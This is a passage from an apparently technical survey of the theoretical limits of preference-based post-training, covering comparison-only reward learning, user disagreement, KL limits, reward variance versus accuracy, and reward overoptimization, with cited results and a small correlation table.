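Comparisons leave some things undetermined no matter how many samples are collected. Suppose a model can answer a math question directly or check its work as it goes, and can't tell beforehand which questions are hard. Two thirds of the questions are easy. On those, a direct answer is worth 1 and a checked answer is worth 0.9, because it is longer. On the hard questions, a direct answer is worth 0 and a checked answer is worth 0.8. Always checking is therefore worth 0.87 on average, compared with 0.67 for never checking.

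Annotators who compare the two answers to each question will prefer the direct one two thirds of the time. They would make the same choices if a checked answer to an easy question were worth only 0.1. In that case, always checking would be worth 0.33, and answering directly would be the better strategy. No number of error-free comparisons can distinguish these two cases, because a comparison records only which answer is better, not by how much.

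*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves a general version. It treats a pretrained model as a collection of m strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The questions far outnumber both the strategies and the types of question the model can distinguish. For every such model and every training method that uses only comparisons, there is a true reward for which the trained model does worse than the best achievable by a factor of at least order √m. With 100 strategies, this factor is about 10, up to a constant.

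The theorem holds even if the developer has unlimited computation and can choose unlimited, error-free comparisons during training. Its benchmark is only the best model that training could produce from the same strategies. It therefore does not need premise 4, and it needs only a weak form of premise 5. It does assume that the model cannot tell some questions apart. If the model in the example could recognize hard questions, comparisons would be enough to teach it the better strategy for each kind.

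Noise in the comparisons can help show how much better one answer is than another. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the direct answer to an easy question 52% of the time if it were worth 0.1 more than the alternative, but 71% of the time if it were worth 0.9 more, so the frequencies would distinguish the two cases. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that annotators' mistakes follow this formula. They also prove that a different formula, in which the first answer wins with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), allows a loss of order m. Under that formula, answers worth 0.9 and 0.3 give the same 75% win rate as answers worth 0.009 and 0.003, so the comparisons don't show which questions matter most.

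Disagreement between people causes a similar loss, even if each person follows the standard formula. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has utilities u between 0 and 1 and prefers response A to B with probability σ(s·(u(A) − u(B))). A larger s means more decisive users. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s.)

Suppose s = 5 and 60% of users value A at 0.4 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The larger group picks A 88% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A wins 53% of all comparisons. A single reward fitted to these comparisons ranks A first, although A's average utility is 0.24 and B's is 0.40.

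If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility at s = 5, however many users take part. For large s, this bound is about 2/s. Under a KL limit, RLHF can do much worse, and its loss may grow exponentially in s. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat more than half the time.

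Even a few direct ratings can help a lot. In the math example, rating one checked answer to an easy question would show whether it is worth 0.9 or 0.1. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a number of ratings proportional to log² m is enough to reduce the loss to a constant factor. Raters could flag especially poor answers or say how much better one answer is than another.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether annotation discourages *backtracking*, in which a model reconsiders an earlier step. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. The annotator, Gemini 2.0 Pro, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This fits the theory, but the annotator was a language model, and because both answers were correct, backtracking could only make an answer longer.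 Developers can avoid the problem in mathematics by using verifiable rewards, but it is harder to avoid for research reports or trip plans, where someone has to judge the result.

### How far the optimizer can go

Best-of-N can return only responses that π_ref produces, whereas an algorithm in OPS can return any set that fits the budget. If π_ref gives a certain response once in a trillion draws, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a trillion. A larger N makes rare responses more likely to be found, but Huang and colleagues proved that it also raises the worst-case regret.

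A limit on the KL divergence restricts the search much less. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 from π_ref could give the one-in-a-trillion response 39% of the time. A KL penalty on a bounded reward gives more protection than a limit does, but not when optimization pressure is high or when a long training run keeps resetting π_ref.

Malik and colleagues' training experiments show that the reward model has to suit the policy. They used PPO to train Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, against 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks, and DPO on the same kind of preference data raised the average to 60.3. PPO did about as well as DPO with every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, so higher accuracy within that range helped little.

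The results were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different language models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. This happened even with some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark. One possible reason is that these reward models were less accurate on this policy's outputs, as we would expect from premises 1 and 3. Another is that the optimizer barely changed the policy.

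### Accurate reward models that train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be almost useless for training. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. It doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, but training depends on that gap. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely to the extent that it scores above the policy's average, so if the responses the policy usually produces all score about the same, the policy hardly changes.

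The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of r̂(x, y) over responses y drawn from the current policy. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and two reward models both rank them correctly. A model that scores them 0.50 and 0.51 has a reward variance of 0.000025, while one that scores them 0.2 and 0.8 has a reward variance of 0.09.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the initial variance. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 3,600, so the lower bound on training time is about 15 times as high for the flatter reward model. The theorem holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true reward with its sign reversed, so low variance delays harm as well as improvement.

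A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every pair of responses correctly, but training on it takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly, but training on it improves the true reward quickly because the model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response.

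To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a stronger reward model as the true reward. Five learned reward models each ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs from π_ref correctly. A sixth ranked every pair as the true reward did, but its scores were closer together. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale so that the differences in variance did not come from the units. The table shows how well each property predicted the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

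| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on responses from π_ref | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses in the preference dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and flat. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with improvement. In the first two passes, training on some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

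Variance therefore affects how quickly training makes progress, and accuracy affects how long it continues to do so. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may be why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results much better than PPO results in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

Limited training time also weakens premise 3. The OPS theorem allows unlimited computation, but developers often stop after a few passes. If the reward is flat, the policy will still be close to π_ref when they stop, so it will have done little harm but also improved little.

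### Fixed labels

Premise 4 is false in iterated RLHF, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this iteration as the core of RLHF. This is a major difference from OPS, whose impossibility result no longer holds if the algorithm gets a few adaptive rounds.

The premise does hold when a developer runs DPO once on a public dataset. It also holds for best-of-N in a deployed product, since nobody can label the candidates for a user's question before the user gets a reply.

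Collecting new labels also has limits. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* assumes that prompts arrive at random, so even a developer who can choose which responses to compare sees the problematic prompts only 0.1% of the time. If the labels are comparisons, the loss that Zhao and colleagues prove exists remains no matter how many more the developer collects.

### Near the best, or better than before

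Developers usually need only a model that is better than π_ref, which is much easier to achieve than the best possible response. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each method with the best policy within its KL limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that Nash learning keeps its guarantee under a KL penalty when its policy is compared with policies that are no further from π_ref.

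The impossibility theorem does not rule out large improvements of this kind. In the newsletter example, spreading the budget over the four local groups reaches only 55% of the maximum number of people, but that is over 40 times as many as a random campaign of ten newsletters would typically reach.

Improvement over π_ref is not guaranteed, though, as the clinical notes example showed. A developer can avoid doing worse than π_ref by keeping it, but can guarantee an improvement only if the data cover some better policy.

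The premise is closer to the truth when a developer wants responses far better than any the model now produces. If a program can check such responses, the developer can measure as many as necessary and isn't limited to a fixed sample. But if only people can judge them, and only by comparison, the situation is much more like OPS.

### A real danger or a worst case?

The theorems are worth treating as a warning mainly because the failures they describe don't require an adversary. In the proofs, the reward function is chosen to defeat the algorithm. In practice, optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates, which can have the same effect. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimizing an imperfect reward often raised the true reward up to a critical point and then lowered it. Gao and colleagues saw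 the same pattern in language models.

More data of the same kind may not help either, because the limits on comparisons apply directly to preference training and remain even with infinite data. Developers also can't rely on held-out accuracy to reveal the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough and recommends testing the finished system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts.

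One reason to doubt that the theorems matter in practice is that nobody has shown that human preferences resemble the hard functions, for which good and bad elements look identical in almost every sample. Language is more regular than that. For example, an invented blood pressure is the same kind of mistake in a common clinical note as in a rare one, so a few labels can teach a reward model to recognize it in other notes.

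RLHF also works well in practice with reward models that are far from being accurate everywhere, as Malik and colleagues' results show. If the true reward falls during training, it usually rises first, so a developer who stops in time keeps the gain. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. The coverage bounds also explain the observed failures without an impossibility theorem. In those bounds, the possible loss grows gradually as the policy moves away from π_ref.

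The doubters are right that the OPS theorem does not carry over to ordinary RLHF, because developers can collect new labels and are satisfied with much less than the global optimum. But this doesn't make it safe to maximize a reward model without limit, since the evidence of overoptimization comes from experiments, not from the theorem. The theorem is most relevant to a developer who trains for a long time on one fixed set of comparisons, hoping to find responses far better than any in the data.
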